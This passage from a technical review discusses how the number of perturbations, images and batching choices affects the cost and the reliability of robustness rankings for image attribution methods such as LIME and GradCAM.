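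Far fewer perturbations per image are enough when the goal is an average over many images. A single perturbation gives an unbiased estimate of an image's Avg-Sensitivity, and the errors partly cancel across images. A test on 1,000 images could then use 2,000 maps instead of the 51,000 needed for 50 perturbations each. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) similarly reports that its stability score for LIME and SHAP depended little on the number of repeated runs on an unchanged input.

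However, an average hardly reflects rare but drastic changes. Reporting both the average and the maximum, as *DocXEval* does, requires no extra maps if both use the same perturbations. The local Lipschitz estimate and relative stability could also reuse those maps if the perturbations suit each measure.

#### Fewer images, larger batches and faster methods

Klein and colleagues computed maps for up to 1,000 images per dataset but scored only 50 of them. Scoring fewer images saves time without making any one image's score less accurate, but a few unusual images can then dominate an average, and it is easy to miss a type of image on which a method fails.

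Batching (processing several images at once) reduces the time per pass but not the number of passes. It suits a genetic algorithm better than Bayesian optimization, because a genetic algorithm can evaluate a whole generation together, while Bayesian optimization normally needs each result before choosing the next perturbation. Memory limits the batch size. Klein and colleagues processed only 2 images at a time on a 40-gigabyte GPU, because some of their metrics create many altered copies of each image.

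A faster explanation method reduces $C$ itself. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a second network to predict which pixels matter, so that a new image doesn't need its own long series of occlusions. Training this network takes time upfront. They evaluate the new method's stability with Avg-Sensitivity, but the score doesn't apply to the occlusion method it replaces.

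### How small budgets affect rankings

Published budgets differ enormously, even for similar metrics:

| Study | Images | Perturbations per image | Maps per method and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues, Max-Sensitivity | 50 | 10 | 550 |
| Nishankar and colleagues | 1,000 | 3 | 4,000 |
| *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* | 256 | 50 | 13,056 |
| Huang and colleagues, genetic algorithm | 100 | 500,000 | 50 million |

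No published experiment seems to vary only the number of perturbations and track the ranking, but an example shows how the ranking could change. Suppose every perturbation moves method A's map by 0.3, while method B's map moves by 1.0 for one perturbation in a hundred and by 0.1 for the rest. With 3 sampled perturbations, B's average Max-Sensitivity is 0.13, so B looks steadier. With 50, it is 0.46, so A looks steadier. The order reverses at about 25.

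Huang and colleagues' results for 20 ImageNet photographs suggest that real methods can differ in this way. In the worst case, the correlation between maps fell to 0.16 for gradient × input and 0.23 for GradCAM, a modest difference. But a random perturbation typically had about a 1 percent chance of pushing the correlation below 0.4 for gradient × input, and a $10^{-43}$ chance for GradCAM. Testing with random perturbations would therefore sometimes reveal gradient × input's failures but practically never GradCAM's, which would greatly exaggerate GradCAM's advantage against an attacker.

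Saving time inside the explanation method can also affect the ranking. Klein and colleagues used a fixed grid for LIME because recomputing segments for every perturbation would have taken too long. The grid divides a 224-by-224 image into 196 squares, but they used only 10 random samples to estimate the importance of every square. Huang and colleagues warn that LIME gives inconsistent maps from run to run when it has fewer samples than segments. LIME's robustness rank in this benchmark may therefore reflect its small sample as much as its response to the perturbations.

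Klein and colleagues also adjusted a metric's settings if its scores barely distinguished the methods. For the local Lipschitz estimate, the resulting noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 for ImageNet and 0.0002 for retinal scans. They finished these adjustments before ranking the methods, which prevented them from choosing a preferred winner. Still, selecting settings that separate the methods can make small differences look more important than they are.

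In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the threshold for a significant difference is 5.34 ranks. It depends on the number of methods and networks, so adding perturbations or images wouldn't lower it. Halving it would take four times as many networks, and so about four times the computation.

Researchers can check whether they have used enough perturbations without computing any more maps. If they save the distance for each of 50 perturbations, they can calculate the maximum for random subsets of 3, 10 and 25 and compare how the methods rank. If the ranking is still changing at 50, they need more perturbations to rank the methods. If it has settled, more random perturbations are unlikely to change it, but a targeted search could still find much larger changes in the maps.
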